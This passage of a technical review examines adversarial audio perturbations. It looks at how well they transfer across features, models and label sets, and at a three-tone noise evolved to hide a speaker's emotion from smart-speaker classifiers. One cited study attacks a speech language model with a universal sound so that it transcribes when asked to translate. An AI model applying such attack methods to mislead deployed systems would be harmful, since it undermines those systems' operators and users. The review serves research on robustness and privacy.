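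Deng and colleagues conclude that detectors that use the raw waveform are well protected against attacks made on the other features. However, their experiments with shorter clips suggest that the difference in features may not explain this protection. They cut the perturbed clips to their first 48,000 or 40,000 samples and tested them on models trained for those lengths. When the surrogate and target used the same feature, the transfer rate was between 0.95 and 1.0 for LFCCs, MFCCs and spectrograms, but 0.01 for the waveform.

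Perturbations made on one RawNet failed on another RawNet with the same input and architecture. Transfer rates between RawNets were still 0.0 and 0.01 when Deng and colleagues attacked the 40,000-sample models and then extended the clips by repeating their beginnings. Since transfer to a RawNet fails even when the features match, a rate of 0.0 from models that use LFCCs, MFCCs or spectrograms is weak evidence about the effect of different features.

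Cutting also weakened the waveform perturbations against the ResNets. The rate fell from 0.64 to 0.23 at 48,000 samples and to 0.07 at 40,000 on the LFCC models, but only from 0.99 to 0.97 and 0.82 on the spectrogram models.

Even setting aside the results for shorter clips, the design could not isolate the effect of the features, because every waveform model was a RawNet and every other model was a ResNet. The rates of 0.96 to 1.0 among the ResNets come from models with the same architecture and training data, so transfer between them is likely to be easier than transfer to a detector built by someone else.

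A bias towards one of the two labels could produce the same pattern. About 90% of the training clips were spoofed, and an attack counted as successful only if the target classified a spoofed clip as bona fide. If RawNet tends to classify any disturbed recording as spoofed, perturbations from every other model will fail on it. The spectrogram models may have the opposite tendency, since perturbations from all four types of surrogate misled them easily. Adding random noise at the same level would have tested both possibilities, but the paper doesn't report this control.

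The paper also reports a rate of 0.61 on the waveform model for an attack that used several surrogates at once, but the waveform model was one of those surrogates, so this result is not transfer. The same perturbations scored 0.0 against the RawNets for shorter clips, which were not among the surrogates.

### How quiet were the perturbations?

Deng and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible because the SNRs were between 34.3 and 39.5 decibels, well above a threshold of 20. They did not report a listening test. Their printed formula is

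SNR = 10 · log10(√Σx² / √Σr²),

where x is the speech and r the perturbation. The square roots turn energies into amplitudes, for which the factor should be 20. As printed, the formula halves the standard value, so 39.4 decibels would really be 78.8 and the perturbation would be even quieter than claimed.

That seems inconsistent with the attack's settings. If the speech is as loud as the kitchen command, with an amplitude of 0.1, a perturbation at 78.8 decibels would have an amplitude of about 0.00001, but a single step of the attack moves nearly every sample by 0.001. At 39.4 decibels by the standard formula, the amplitude would be about 0.001, which matches that step, so the formula in the paper is probably a misprint.

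The stated bound of 0.08 does not ensure that the perturbation is inaudible. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a sample by at most 0.04, so the attack never reaches the bound. A perturbation that moved every sample by 0.04 would be only 8 decibels below the speech in this example and plainly audible. The reported SNRs imply that most of the steps cancelled out or that the attack stopped early. The SNR is therefore the only support for the claim of inaudibility, and the 20-decibel threshold is doubtful. In a small test by Koerich and colleagues, four listeners noticed a difference in every pair of recordings, although one of the two attacks had an average SNR of 20.2 decibels.

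### A spectrogram attack that did mislead a waveform model

In the same study, Koerich and colleagues found that perturbations made to spectrograms transferred strongly to a waveform model. The models sorted 30-second clips of music into ten genres. The researchers perturbed the spectrograms to mislead one network, rebuilt the sound with the original phase, and gave it to the waveform model. A single large step along the signs of the gradient cut the waveform model's accuracy from 78.0% to 27.9%. An attack with several small steps cut it to 33.4%.

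This shows that not all waveform models are immune, but the second network was atypical because its first layer was a fixed bank of filters that split the sound into frequency bands, as a spectrogram does. The attack that transferred best was also the loudest, with an average SNR of 14.6 decibels, and the study did not compare it with random noise at that level. Some of the damage may have come from the perturbation masking the speech.

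### Speaker verification: changing one thing at a time

In *Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) trained the same type of recurrent network on the same speech corpus, YOHO, once with mel spectra and once with MFCCs. They perturbed the mel spectra to mislead the mel-spectrum network and rebuilt the audio with Griffin-Lim. On this audio, the MFCC network's accuracy fell from 81% to 62.25%, and the share of impostors it accepted rose from 16% to 46%.

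The 81% and 16% figures come from clean recordings that had gone through the same rebuilding, so they already include its effect on performance. Without rebuilding, the MFCC network was 87.5% accurate and accepted 4.9% of impostors. A direct attack on its features, with no conversion to sound, cut its accuracy to 25.75%. The transferred attack was much weaker, but some of that difference may come from the conversion.

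Changing the corpus as well did not reduce the effect in this study. Perturbations from a mel-spectrum network trained on another corpus, NTIMIT, cut the accuracy of the YOHO network with MFCCs from 81.55% to 58.93%. The test recordings also came from NTIMIT, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

To test whether listeners could hear the perturbation, Kreuk and colleagues played them a rebuilt clean recording and a rebuilt perturbed one, then repeated one of the two. Listeners identified the repeated recording 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Both versions contained artefacts from the rebuilding, so the test does not show that the perturbation would be inaudible in the original recording.

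In *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019) tested transfer between systems that differed in features, then in model, then in both. An i-vector system summarises an utterance with a statistical model, while an x-vector system uses a neural network. The surrogates were i-vector systems with log power spectra or MFCCs, and all the targets used MFCCs. The table gives the equal error rate in per cent, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

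| Difference between surrogate and target | No attack | Size 1 | Size 5 | Size 10 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 7.2 | 13.8 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 74.6 |
| Model | 6.6 | 14.1 | 57.4 | 74.3 | 60.9 |
| Features and model | 6.6 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 37.5 | 43.9 |

The first and last rows are comparable because both use the same perturbations, with sizes that refer to log power spectra. At sizes 1 and 5, changing the model as well as the features removed more than half of the increase in the error rate. The sizes in the middle row refer to MFCCs, so the same size does not mean the same loudness as in the other rows. The perturbed MFCCs also went straight into the target without being converted to sound. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a change of model matters less than a change of features.

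Equal error rates above 50% are hard to explain by masking, because noise that destroys all information about the speaker makes the scores uninformative and pushes the rate toward 50%. When the rate was 74.6%, the target tended to score impostors higher than the real speakers, which is what the perturbations were designed to achieve. When both features and model differed, the equal error rate never exceeded 50%, even for larger perturbations than those in the table. But false acceptances rose by about 30 percentage points, which Li and colleagues would not expect from ordinary noise.

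The strong results came from perturbations that people might hear. Li and colleagues ran the same type of listening test as Kreuk and colleagues, and listeners were right 51.5% of the time, but this result covers only perturbations of size 1. At that size, perturbations made on a model that differed from the target only in its features raised the error rate from 7.2% to 13.8%, whereas a direct attack on the target's features raised it to 97.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can hear a small noise at size 20.

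Transfer between speaker models can also depend on the direction. In *Who is Real Bob?* (2019), attacks transferred less well from i-vector systems to systems based only on Gaussian mixture models, an older statistical method, than in the reverse direction. The paper also reported less transfer between systems that differed more.

### Sound events: loudness and network design again

In *A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2020), Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues used classifiers that assign everyday sounds one of 41 labels, such as "clarinet" and "fireworks". Their surrogate was VGG13, a convolutional network that takes log mel energies as input. They computed the gradient through the front end and changed the waveform directly, so they did not have to reconstruct audio from altered features.

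The perturbations misled two other networks with identical log mel features on 41.4% and 43.9% of clips. The rate was 8.9% on a DenseNet, another kind of convolutional network, with log mel energies taken at shorter intervals, and 4.5% on a DenseNet with the raw waveform. Each perturbation targeted a specific wrong label. The two networks with identical features returned that label for 23.6% and 30.6% of clips, and each DenseNet returned it for only 0.2%.

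Subramanian and colleagues attribute the drop to the different inputs. But the surrogate and the two better targets came from one research team and both DenseNets came from another, so the fall from about 42% to 8.9% may be due as much to architecture and training as to the front end's settings. The drop from 8.9% to 4.5% between the two DenseNets is better evidence about features. Normalising the surrogate's features differently had little effect: the rates on the two better targets were 38.9% and 41.9%.

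An earlier experiment with the same models suggests that some of the weaker transfer may be ordinary noise damage. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) found that white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels changed the models' predictions on 21% of clips, on average. The transferred perturbations in the 2020 study were quieter, typically at 27 to 30 decibels, but random noise at that level may still account for much of a 4.5% transfer rate. The perturbations that changed the waveform DenseNet's predictions did so mostly on clips where its confidence was already low. Before the attack, it gave the correct label an average probability of 0.57 on the clips where its prediction changed, compared with 0.90 on the rest.

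The 2019 experiment used much smaller perturbations and tested every model as both surrogate and target. Perturbations from the waveform DenseNet misled the three log mel models from the other team on 2% to 3% of clips, and none succeeded in the reverse direction. Between the two DenseNets, the rates were 0.61% from waveform to log mel and 0.20% from log mel to waveform. With 246 clips and two attacks, these rates represent three successes and one success, respectively, which are too few to compare.

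As in the study by Deng and colleagues, perturbations in the sound-event experiment transferred more easily from the waveform model than to it. Loudness may explain the difference in this experiment. Both attacks searched for a small perturbation that would mislead the surrogate, and the waveform DenseNet needed larger ones. Their average SNRs were 42 and 46 decibels, compared with 55 and 56 for the log mel DenseNet, so they were 10 to 14 decibels louder, with 3 to 5 times the amplitude. Loudness cannot explain the asymmetry in the study by Deng and colleagues, where the SNRs of the individual attacks were nearly equal.

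Features can also affect transfer when the surrogate and the target share them. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) and its later version, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), tested transfer between different convolutional networks. Perturbations transferred less between networks that used MFCCs than between networks that used Fourier or wavelet spectrograms. This is compatible with the strong results for MFCC surrogates in synthetic-speech detection, where the other targets had different features but the same ResNet architecture. MFCCs may help a surrogate's perturbations transfer to other features but not to other networks.

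### Self-supervised features

In a self-supervised front end, J is the Jacobian of a large network. Its rows depend on the training data and change with further training. Two models that take the waveform as input may therefore have very different features.

In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 24 detectors of synthetic singing, each pairing one of eight self-supervised models with one of three types of classifier. Their surrogates used two of the eight models, wav2vec 2.0 base and WavLM large, with a simpler classifier and separate training data. Projected gradient descent, which changed each sample by at most 0.01, made the targets accept between 10% and 75% of the fakes they had previously detected. Attacks designed for better transfer reached higher rates.

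Attacks did not clearly transfer better when the surrogate and target shared a self-supervised model. Averaged over the three classifiers, projected gradient descent had a success rate of 47% on targets with base wav2vec 2.0 and 57% on targets with large WavLM, both of which were used in surrogates. The rate was 63% on targets with base WavLM, which no surrogate used. It was lowest, at 15%, on targets with XLSR, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. XLSR belongs to the same architecture family as wav2vec 2.0 and also takes waveforms as input, so these similarities do not guarantee similar gradients.

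All 24 targets take the waveform as input, so these results also weaken the case for using raw waveform input as a defence. They do not directly contradict the study by Deng and colleagues, in which perturbations failed to transfer between RawNets, because the networks, recordings and perturbation levels were all different.

An attacker can also alter self-supervised features directly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) did this and then turned the altered features back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features. The surrogate was Whisper small, and one target was a recogniser based on wav2vec 2.0. That target's word error rate on the resulting speech was 42.1%, much higher than with perturbations applied directly to the waveform.

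Turning altered features back into sound therefore does not always weaken an attack. But a vocoder regenerates the whole recording, so some of the errors may come from that process instead of the perturbation. Measuring the error rate on speech that the vocoder has rebuilt from unaltered features can separate the two, as Kreuk and colleagues used rebuilt clean recordings for comparison.

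## What changes when the classes differ

A classifier's front end limits what reaches its network, while the label set matters when the network's scores become an answer. The label set affects how easily a perturbation changes that answer and whether the change counts as a success.

### Untargeted and targeted aims

In an untargeted attack, the maker only has to lower the surrogate's score for the correct emotion. Suppose the target's only classes for the irritated kitchen command are "angry", "calm" and "bored", and the surrogate has no "bored" class. If the perturbation removes enough of the evidence for anger, "calm" or "bored" will score highest on the target. The surrogate must have a class for the correct emotion, but the maker doesn't use the target's list of classes.

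A targeted attack raises the score of one chosen class. If the attacker wants the answer "bored" and the surrogate lacks that class, there is no gradient to follow. An attack aimed at "surprised" may succeed every time on a surrogate with that class, but a target without it cannot give that answer. The target must therefore have the chosen class, and the surrogate must have either that class or a substitute the attacker can use.

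*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that shows how the list of classes affects an untargeted attack. Its classifiers compute linear scores from a vector of features, so the boundary between the correct class and each rival is flat. The margin m is the distance from the clip's features to the nearest of these boundaries. A perturbation that moves the features by r cannot change the answer if ‖r‖ < m.

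Suppose the kitchen command lies 1.0 from the boundary with "fearful", 1.6 from the boundary with "sad" and further from all the others. A movement of 1.2 can change the answer only if "fearful" is one of the target's classes. Adding a class while leaving the other boundaries in place can shrink the margin but not widen it. Real targets with more classes are separately trained models whose boundaries all differ, so they are not necessarily easier to fool.

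### How emotion lists can differ

Testa and colleagues use a surrogate with eight classes: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, disgust and surprised. Four of their seven targets have the same classes. A perturbation that turns "angry" into "sad" on the surrogate may turn it into "happy" on one of these targets, and both changes count as successes. The same label may also describe different speech in different datasets, because actors in one may shout when they are angry while those in another speak coldly.

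Some class lists merge classes, such as by counting calm as neutral. Suppose a noise changes the surrogate's answer on 70 of 100 calm clips, and 40 of those become "neutral". A target that behaved exactly like the surrogate, except that it merged the two classes, would make only 30 errors. If only the surrogate merges them, changing "calm" to "neutral" would be an error for the target but would not change the surrogate's output, so optimising the noise on the surrogate would not favour that change.

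A class can also be missing from the target. If the missing class is the true emotion, the target cannot answer correctly even without the perturbation, so the clip cannot be used to measure the perturbation's effect. If it is the false answer, a success on the surrogate can disappear. Suppose the speaker of the kitchen command is angry, and the surrogate scores the perturbed clip 0.45 for fearful, 0.35 for angry, 0.10 for sad, 0.04 for neutral, 0.02 for happy and 0.04 for the other three emotions combined. The surrogate wrongly answers "fearful". If every class except neutral, happy, sad and angry is removed and the remaining scores are rescaled to add up to 1, the score for angry rises to 0.35/0.51, or 0.69, and the answer is correct again.

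Other targets have finer classes. One combines five emotions with the speaker's sex, giving ten classes. If a noise changes its output from "angry, female" to "angry, male", the label is wrong but the emotion is still right, so the noise hasn't hidden the speaker's anger.

If the two classifiers share no classes, fooling the surrogate shows only that the noise disturbed the cues the surrogate uses to recognize emotion. Whether the same noise misleads a classifier that identifies speakers, for example, depends on how much the two classifiers rely on the same sounds. The test clips also need speaker labels, because emotion labels cannot be used to check the second classifier's answers.

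### Counting successes

Success rates should include only clips that the target classified correctly before the perturbation, because the perturbation did not cause the errors the target was already making. Suppose a target classifies 68 of 100 clean clips correctly, and a perturbation makes it misclassify 34 of these while the other 32 clips stay wrong. The target's error rate is now 66%, but the perturbation's success rate is 34 out of 68, or 50%.

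Testa and colleagues followed this rule. Before adding any noise, they also removed clips that the surrogate misclassified or that the speech recogniser could not transcribe. The remaining clips are easy for several models to process correctly, so the success rates may not apply to ordinary speech.

When the lists differ, researchers also need to state in advance which target labels are correct for each true emotion. Testa and colleagues tested on TESS clips with five emotions, including neutral, but two of their targets have "calm" and not "neutral". Neutral clips enter the calculation for these two targets only if "calm" counts as correct, because otherwise the targets can never classify them correctly. The choice also affects targets that have both labels, because a strict count treats a change from "neutral" to "calm" as a full success for the attack. The paper gives no rule for these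 cases.

The count also needs a control, which is random noise matched to the perturbation as in the test for masking. If the perturbation misleads the target on 30% of clips and the noise does so on 22%, optimising the perturbation accounts for only 8 of the 30 percentage points. Testa and colleagues did not report such a control.

### What random answers would score

A useful benchmark is a target whose answers no longer depend on the true emotion at all. Let p_c be the share of clips with true emotion c, and q_c the share of answers that name c. If the answers are independent of the truth, then

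misclassification rate = 1 − Σ p_c q_c.

If the target chooses uniformly among K labels, every q_c is 1/K. The shares p_c add up to 1, so the rate is 1 − 1/K. The rate is also 1 − 1/K if the target assigns the same label to every clip and the test set contains equal numbers of all K classes. This benchmark is 75% for four classes, 87.5% for eight and 90% for ten.

The same misclassification rate can therefore reflect a stronger or weaker effect, depending on how many classes the target has. Suppose a noise has no effect on a share s of the clips and makes the classifier choose uniformly at random among its K classes on the rest. The misclassification rate is then (1 − s)(1 − 1/K). If that rate is 70%, the noise left 7% of clips unaffected with four classes, 20% with eight and 22% with ten.

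A rate below 1 − Σ p_c q_c means that the target still outputs the correct emotion more often than chance would explain, and a rate above it means that the target does so less often. Attacks by Mousavi and colleagues, which had full access to the target and an SNR of 30 decibels, produced a rate above the chance level. They cut the accuracy of a four-class emotion classifier from 67.5% to 0.8%, so they misled it on nearly 99% of the clips it had classified correctly. Random answers would have been wrong on 75% of those clips. The 99% is high partly because a clip counted as a success if any of four attacks worked on it.

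The simpler benchmark of 1 − 1/K can be misleading if the test set lacks some of the target's classes. The table shows both kinds of failure for the label lists of Testa and colleagues. It assumes equal numbers of clips for each emotion in the target's label list and counts "calm" as an error for neutral clips.

| Target's labels | Test emotions it can name | Rate if answers are uniformly random | Rate if every answer is the same |
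|---|---|---|---|
| Eight emotions | neutral, angry, happy, sad, fearful | 87.5% | 80% or 100% |
| Calm, happy, fearful, disgust | happy, fearful | 75% | 50% or 100% |
| Neutral, happy, sad, angry | all four | 75% | 75% |
| Five emotions, each for two sexes | angry, fearful, happy, sad | 90%, or 80% if only the emotion counts | 75% or 100% |

The lower value in the last column applies if the repeated answer is correct for some of the clips. If an unfamiliar beep makes an eight-class target answer "surprised" for every clip, the misclassification rate is 100%, because that answer is wrong for every test clip. The rate would be 80% if the target always answered "angry". The difference between these rates does not measure how well the noise hides emotion.

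The evasion success rate (ESR) has a lower benchmark because it also requires a correct transcript. An emotion classifier that answers at random from eight classes is wrong 87.5% of the time. If the speech recogniser transcribes 90% of the perturbed clips correctly, independently of the classifier's errors, the ESR is 0.875 × 0.9, or about 79%.

### False labels that reveal the true ones

For someone who wants to hide their emotions, a misclassification rate of 100% can be worse than 75%. If a classifier labels every angry clip "happy", every happy clip "sad" and every sad clip "angry", it is always wrong, but anyone who knows the pattern can recover every emotion. Testa and colleagues checked for such patterns with normalised mutual information (NMI) and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC).

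NMI measures how much the target's answer F reduces uncertainty about the true emotion T. The uncertainty, or entropy, is H(T) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, and H(T|F) is the average uncertainty that remains once the answer is known. A common definition is

NMI = (H(T) − H(T|F)) / √(H(T) · H(F)).

It is 0 if the answers are independent of the emotions and 1 if they correspond one to one, whether or not the labels are correct.

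The MCC compares the number of correct answers with the number expected by chance. For N clips, of which C are correct, let t_k be the number of clips that belong to class k and a_k the number of answers that name it. For several classes, the usual formula is

MCC = (C·N − Σ t_k a_k) / √((N² − Σ t_k²)(N² − Σ a_k²)).

Here is an invented example with 60 perturbed clips.

| True emotion | Answer "angry" | Answer "happy" | Answer "sad" |
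|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Happy | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Sad | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Only 6 of the 60 answers are correct, so the misclassification rate is 90%, well above the 67% that random answers would give. Every row and column adds up to 20, so the MCC is (6 · 60 − 1,200)/(3,600 − 1,200) = −0.35. The three emotions are equally common, so H(T) = log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once the answer is known, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 1.157 bits. The NMI is therefore (1.585 − 1.157)/1.585 = 0.27.

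Even with an NMI of 0.27, someone who knows this table would be right 70% of the time if they read every "happy" as angry, every "sad" as happy and every "angry" as sad. Blind guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The MCC is even easier to misread. If a classifier swaps K equally common emotions one to one, so that no answer is correct, the MCC is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and −0.14 for eight. The MCC can therefore be close to zero even when each true emotion can be worked out from the false label.

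Testa and colleagues report MCCs from −0.289 to 0.290 and NMIs from 0.089 to 0.361 across their seven targets. They conclude that the correlations are very weak and that the false labels do not reveal the true ones. The lowest NMI supports this for one eight-class target, but the highest, for the wav2vec target, exceeds the value in the example above. Confusion tables with the same NMI can differ in how accurately the true labels can be guessed from the false ones, so we would need the full tables to tell how much the wav2vec target's false labels reveal.

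The MCC of −0.289 for the wav2vec target is also hard to reconcile with its ESR of about 30%. With four equally common emotions, the MCC is negative only if fewer than a quarter of the answers are correct. At least 45% of the clips would then have to be both misclassified and wrongly transcribed. This seems unlikely, because the same noise reached an ESR of 85% on another target. Testa and colleagues may have calculated the MCC from only some of the clips.

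The company operating the classifier must find a pattern before it can exploit it. Testa and colleagues assume that the company knows neither the true emotions of the perturbed clips nor the exact noise. It could look for a pattern by adding similar noises to public recordings with known emotions, but the noise differs between households, so the pattern might too. However, the NMI covers only the final labels. The classifier's full scores and the recording itself contain at least as much information about the emotion, so a low NMI does not show that the noise has removed that information.

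### Images: transfer without shared classes

The best evidence on transfer between completely different label sets comes from images. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) found a way to make targeted attacks when the surrogate lacks the class the attacker wants. They first ran ordinary images from the surrogate's classes through the target model and recorded its predictions. If the target tended to classify lizards as snakes, "lizard" could serve as a proxy for "snake". The attacker then perturbed an image until the surrogate classified it as a lizard, hoping the target would classify it as a snake.

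This method requires the attacker to query the target with clean images. But the pairs were mostly intuitive and nearly the same for targets with different architectures, so Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that an attacker might guess them instead. In speech, neutral would be an obvious proxy to try for calm.

The main experiments combined classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 30 broader ones. In each of two tests, the surrogates learned 15 of these and the targets learned the other 15. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255 of the brightness range, and the results included only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. One attack optimised the surrogate's output, and the other optimised its intermediate features to be more like those of the proxy class and less like those of the original image.

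| Wanted class | Proxy | Output attack: any error | Output attack: wanted class | Feature attack: any error | Feature attack: wanted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two dog classes | spaniel | 27.6% | 13.8% | 75.4% | 69.2% |
| Snake | lizard | 31.6% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 56.5% |
| Large vehicle | boat | 25.2% | 1.1% | 59.9% | 2.1% |
| Spider | insect | 28.2% | 7.0% | 55.7% | 44.4% |

The attack on intermediate features did much better, probably because the surrogate's output layer separates classes that the target does not have. Both attacks had the same limit on perturbation size, so size does not explain the difference.

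In the boat example, the perturbation made the target misclassify 59.9% of images, but the target classified only 2.1% of all images as large vehicles. That is less than the 4.3% expected if the errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, so the proxy did not help, even though the target often misclassified clean boats as large vehicles. Success also depended on the starting image. With a lizard as the proxy, the target classified 84% of monkey images as snakes, but only 32% of clothing images.

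Untargeted attacks do not need such pairs. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a network to generate perturbations that work across datasets and models, and Inkawhich and colleagues cite it as an untargeted attack between models with no classes in common. *NAT* (2025) reported that a generator trained to disrupt individual neurons cut the average accuracy of fine-grained classifiers, including ones for bird species and aircraft, from 90.8% to 40.9%. Random guessing among so many classes would score far lower, so the classifiers still recognised many of the images. With 10 queries to the target, accuracy fell to 18.0%.

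An attack on intermediate features can also work without labels. *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) perturbs the input in small steps to lower the standard deviation of one of the surrogate's feature maps, which makes the responses across the map more alike. Outputs that are high when the network detects a feature then tend to fall. The argument applies to any output that depends on detecting features, so the target does not need to be a classifier.

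### Speech: from one task to another

*Characterizing the adversarial vulnerability of speech self-supervised learning* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar label-free attack on speech. The study used two self-supervised models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, as shared front ends for nine tasks, including emotion recognition, speaker identification and transcription. The attack averaged the features from all layers of the shared model and changed the waveform to move this average as far as possible from its original value. It used no information about the task, its classes or the small network that handled it.

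The researchers attacked 100 clips per task in each of three runs. Every clean clip in the four tasks below was classified correctly, so all the errors came from the added sound. The control was Gaussian noise with a similar noise-to-signal ratio. The table gives the percentage of clips misclassified.

| Target's front end and task | Attack made on the same front end | Attack made on the other front end | Gaussian noise |
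|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, keywords | 34.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, spoken intent | 44.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, speaker | 18.7 | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| wav2vec 2.0, emotion | 20.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| HuBERT, keywords | 35.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| HuBERT, spoken intent | 30.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| HuBERT, speaker | 23.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| HuBERT, emotion | 21.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |

The first column of results shows that an attacker who knows the front end can cause errors without knowing the classes. The attack lost much of its effect in every task when the front end was unknown. For emotion, the transferred attack still beat the control by about 8 percentage points on both front ends. That difference is uncertain for wav2vec 2.0, where the standard deviation between runs was 6 points for the attack and 3 for the control. All the emotion results are far below the 75% that random answers from four classes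 would give.

Wu and colleagues did not compare their attack with one that used the task's labels, so it is unclear how much not knowing the classes weakened the attack. Each task also had its own recordings and perturbations, so no single perturbation had to mislead classifiers for several tasks.

Their measurements on the transcription task fit the idea of a margin. Gaussian noise moved the features of wav2vec 2.0 by 30% of their original length but raised the WER only to 0.5%. The attack crafted on HuBERT moved them by 58% and produced a WER of 5.5%, while the direct attack moved them by 81% and produced 19.2%. Small movements apparently left most of the output intact, although the direction of the movement may matter too. Five people were right 58.9% of the time in the same kind of listening test that Kreuk and colleagues used.

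Mousavi and colleagues provide indirect evidence that different speech tasks share a weakness. They retrained large self-supervised models on unlabelled speech so that small perturbations moved the features less, then attacked classifiers for keywords, intent, speakers and emotions. Accuracy under attack rose in all four tasks, by an average of 46.4 percentage points, although the retraining used none of their labels. The attacks had full access to each target classifier, so this result does not show that perturbations transfer between classifiers.

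A perturbation optimised for one task may leave another intact, even in the same model. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) attacked a language model that accepts both speech and written instructions. The researchers optimised a sound that made the model transcribe English speech when the instruction asked for a French translation, then asked the same model for the speaker's gender. A sound optimised using the model's own transcripts left gender detection about as good as it was without an attack. A sound optimised using human transcripts disrupted other tasks more, perhaps because it had overfitted to transcription.

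Noise meant to hide emotion must be selective in this way. The label-free attack by Wu and colleagues would be a poor choice because it damaged transcription as well as emotion recognition. With a similar aim, Testa later altered photographs so that one authorised classifier still worked while others failed, including classifiers trained for a different task.

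## How one noise is evolved on a simple emotion classifier

Testa and colleagues made their noise with DARE-GP (Defeating Acoustic Recognition of Emotion via Genetic Programming), a method they posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in 2023. The noise is meant to hide a user's emotion from the company operating a smart speaker. A small device plays the noise whenever it hears the smart speaker's wake word, so the smart speaker records the command and the noise together.

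### What the method does without

The method is query-free and assumes nothing about the features, network or classes of the company's emotion classifier. It cannot hide emotion that the words express, so Testa and colleagues checked how much emotion the words reveal. They ran common Alexa commands and some of their test sentences through two text sentiment services, Google's and DeepAI's. The ratings were too erratic to reveal much about a speaker's mood. Google's service rated only 8 of 106 texts as clearly positive or negative, and rated "Alexa, cancel the pizza timer" as negative. DeepAI labelled 50 of the texts as not neutral, and rated "Alexa, shut up" as positive.

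The company's speech recogniser is also inaccessible, because many smart speakers offer no interface for reading transcripts. Testa and colleagues instead used an open-source recogniser, Vosk with a Kaldi speech model. For the method to work, noise that causes errors on the surrogate emotion classifier should also cause errors on the company's classifier, and the company's recogniser should correctly transcribe the noisy speech that Vosk transcribes correctly. Testa and colleagues expected a commercial recogniser to tolerate noise at least as well as the open-source one.

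The surrogate has seven densely connected layers, takes MFCCs as input and classifies speech into eight emotions. Its accuracy is 87.7%. Four of the seven targets are more accurate, and the best reaches 96.3%. Testa and colleagues had the surrogate's weights, but the search uses only its softmax scores and computes no gradients, so any classifier that returns scores could replace it.

### Three tones

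The noise consists of three tones, each with its own frequency, amplitude, start and duration.

| Property of each tone | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 to 4,000 Hz |
| Amplitude | 0.0067 to 0.04 |
| Start | 0 to 0.5 seconds |
| Duration | 2.5 to 4.0 seconds |

Twelve numbers therefore describe the whole noise. Over the two-second kitchen command, it is close to a steady chord, since every tone starts within the first half second and lasts beyond the end of the command. Testa and colleagues kept the frequencies within the range of typical speech, partly because regular exposure to sounds beyond human hearing may harm health. They capped the amplitude to protect the transcript and avoid irritating users. They varied the start times and durations because this worked better than one monotonous tone and should be harder to detect.

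These tones are loud compared with most of the perturbations in earlier sections. A sine wave with peak amplitude a has a power of a²/2. If the published amplitudes are peaks on the usual scale from −1 to 1, three tones have a total power of about 0.00007 at the lower limit and 0.0024 at the upper limit. The kitchen command has a power of 0.01, so the SNR would be about 22 decibels with the quietest noise and 6 with the loudest. Even the quietest noise would be too loud for Nafez and colleagues, who require an SNR of at least 27 decibels.

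A tone also concentrates its power in a narrow band, so the loudest tones could mask a cue in a weak band. Suppose a calm voice has a power of 0.0001 in one mel band and irritation raises this by 6 decibels, as in the earlier masking example. A tone at the upper limit adds 0.0008 to both voices and shrinks the difference between them to about 1.2 decibels. A tone at the lower limit adds only 0.00002, which leaves a difference of more than 5 decibels and is too little to mask the cue.

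A loud, steady tone shows up in all the common audio features. It appears as a horizontal line in a spectrogram, raises one or two neighbouring bands of a mel spectrogram, and adds to one pitch class (or two adjacent ones) of a chroma feature. It changes nearly all the MFCCs, because each coefficient is a weighted sum over all the bands. It is therefore plausible that the tones still affect a target classifier that uses other features, though changing the features may not change its prediction.

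The small number of parameters may also help the noise transfer. An attack that sets 32,000 samples separately can fit quirks that only the surrogate has, whereas a search over twelve numbers can choose little beyond which frequencies to disturb and how strongly. Testa and colleagues do not make this argument or test it, for instance by comparing noises made of three tones with noises made of thirty.

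The paper calls the noises hearable, and people hear the allowed frequencies well. Syracuse University's article about the project, *Smart Speakers, Smarter Protection*, instead describes a mild noise that only the smart speaker picks up. The device can play the noises quietly because its loudspeaker touches the smart speaker, so the vibrations also travel through the casing. In a survey of 19 students, nine called the noise completely inaudible.

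### The search, step by step

Genetic programming imitates natural selection. Many researchers would call this version a genetic algorithm, because it evolves lists of numbers and not programs. Each candidate, or "individual", is a list of twelve numbers. The program uses only clips that both the surrogate and the recogniser get right without noise, and it proceeds as follows.

1. It creates a starting population of candidates.
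2. It turns each candidate into sound and adds this to a random subset of the training clips.
3. It runs the mixed clips through the surrogate and the recogniser and gives the candidate a fitness score.
4. It picks three candidates at random, keeps the fittest and repeats this "tournament" until it has enough parents.
5. It pairs up the parents and, with a probability of 0.5, exchanges some of their numbers (crossover).
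6. With a probability of 0.1, it changes a candidate by shuffling its numbers (mutation).
7. It returns to step 2 with the new population. After the last generation, it chooses the noise with the highest evasion success rate on separate validation clips.

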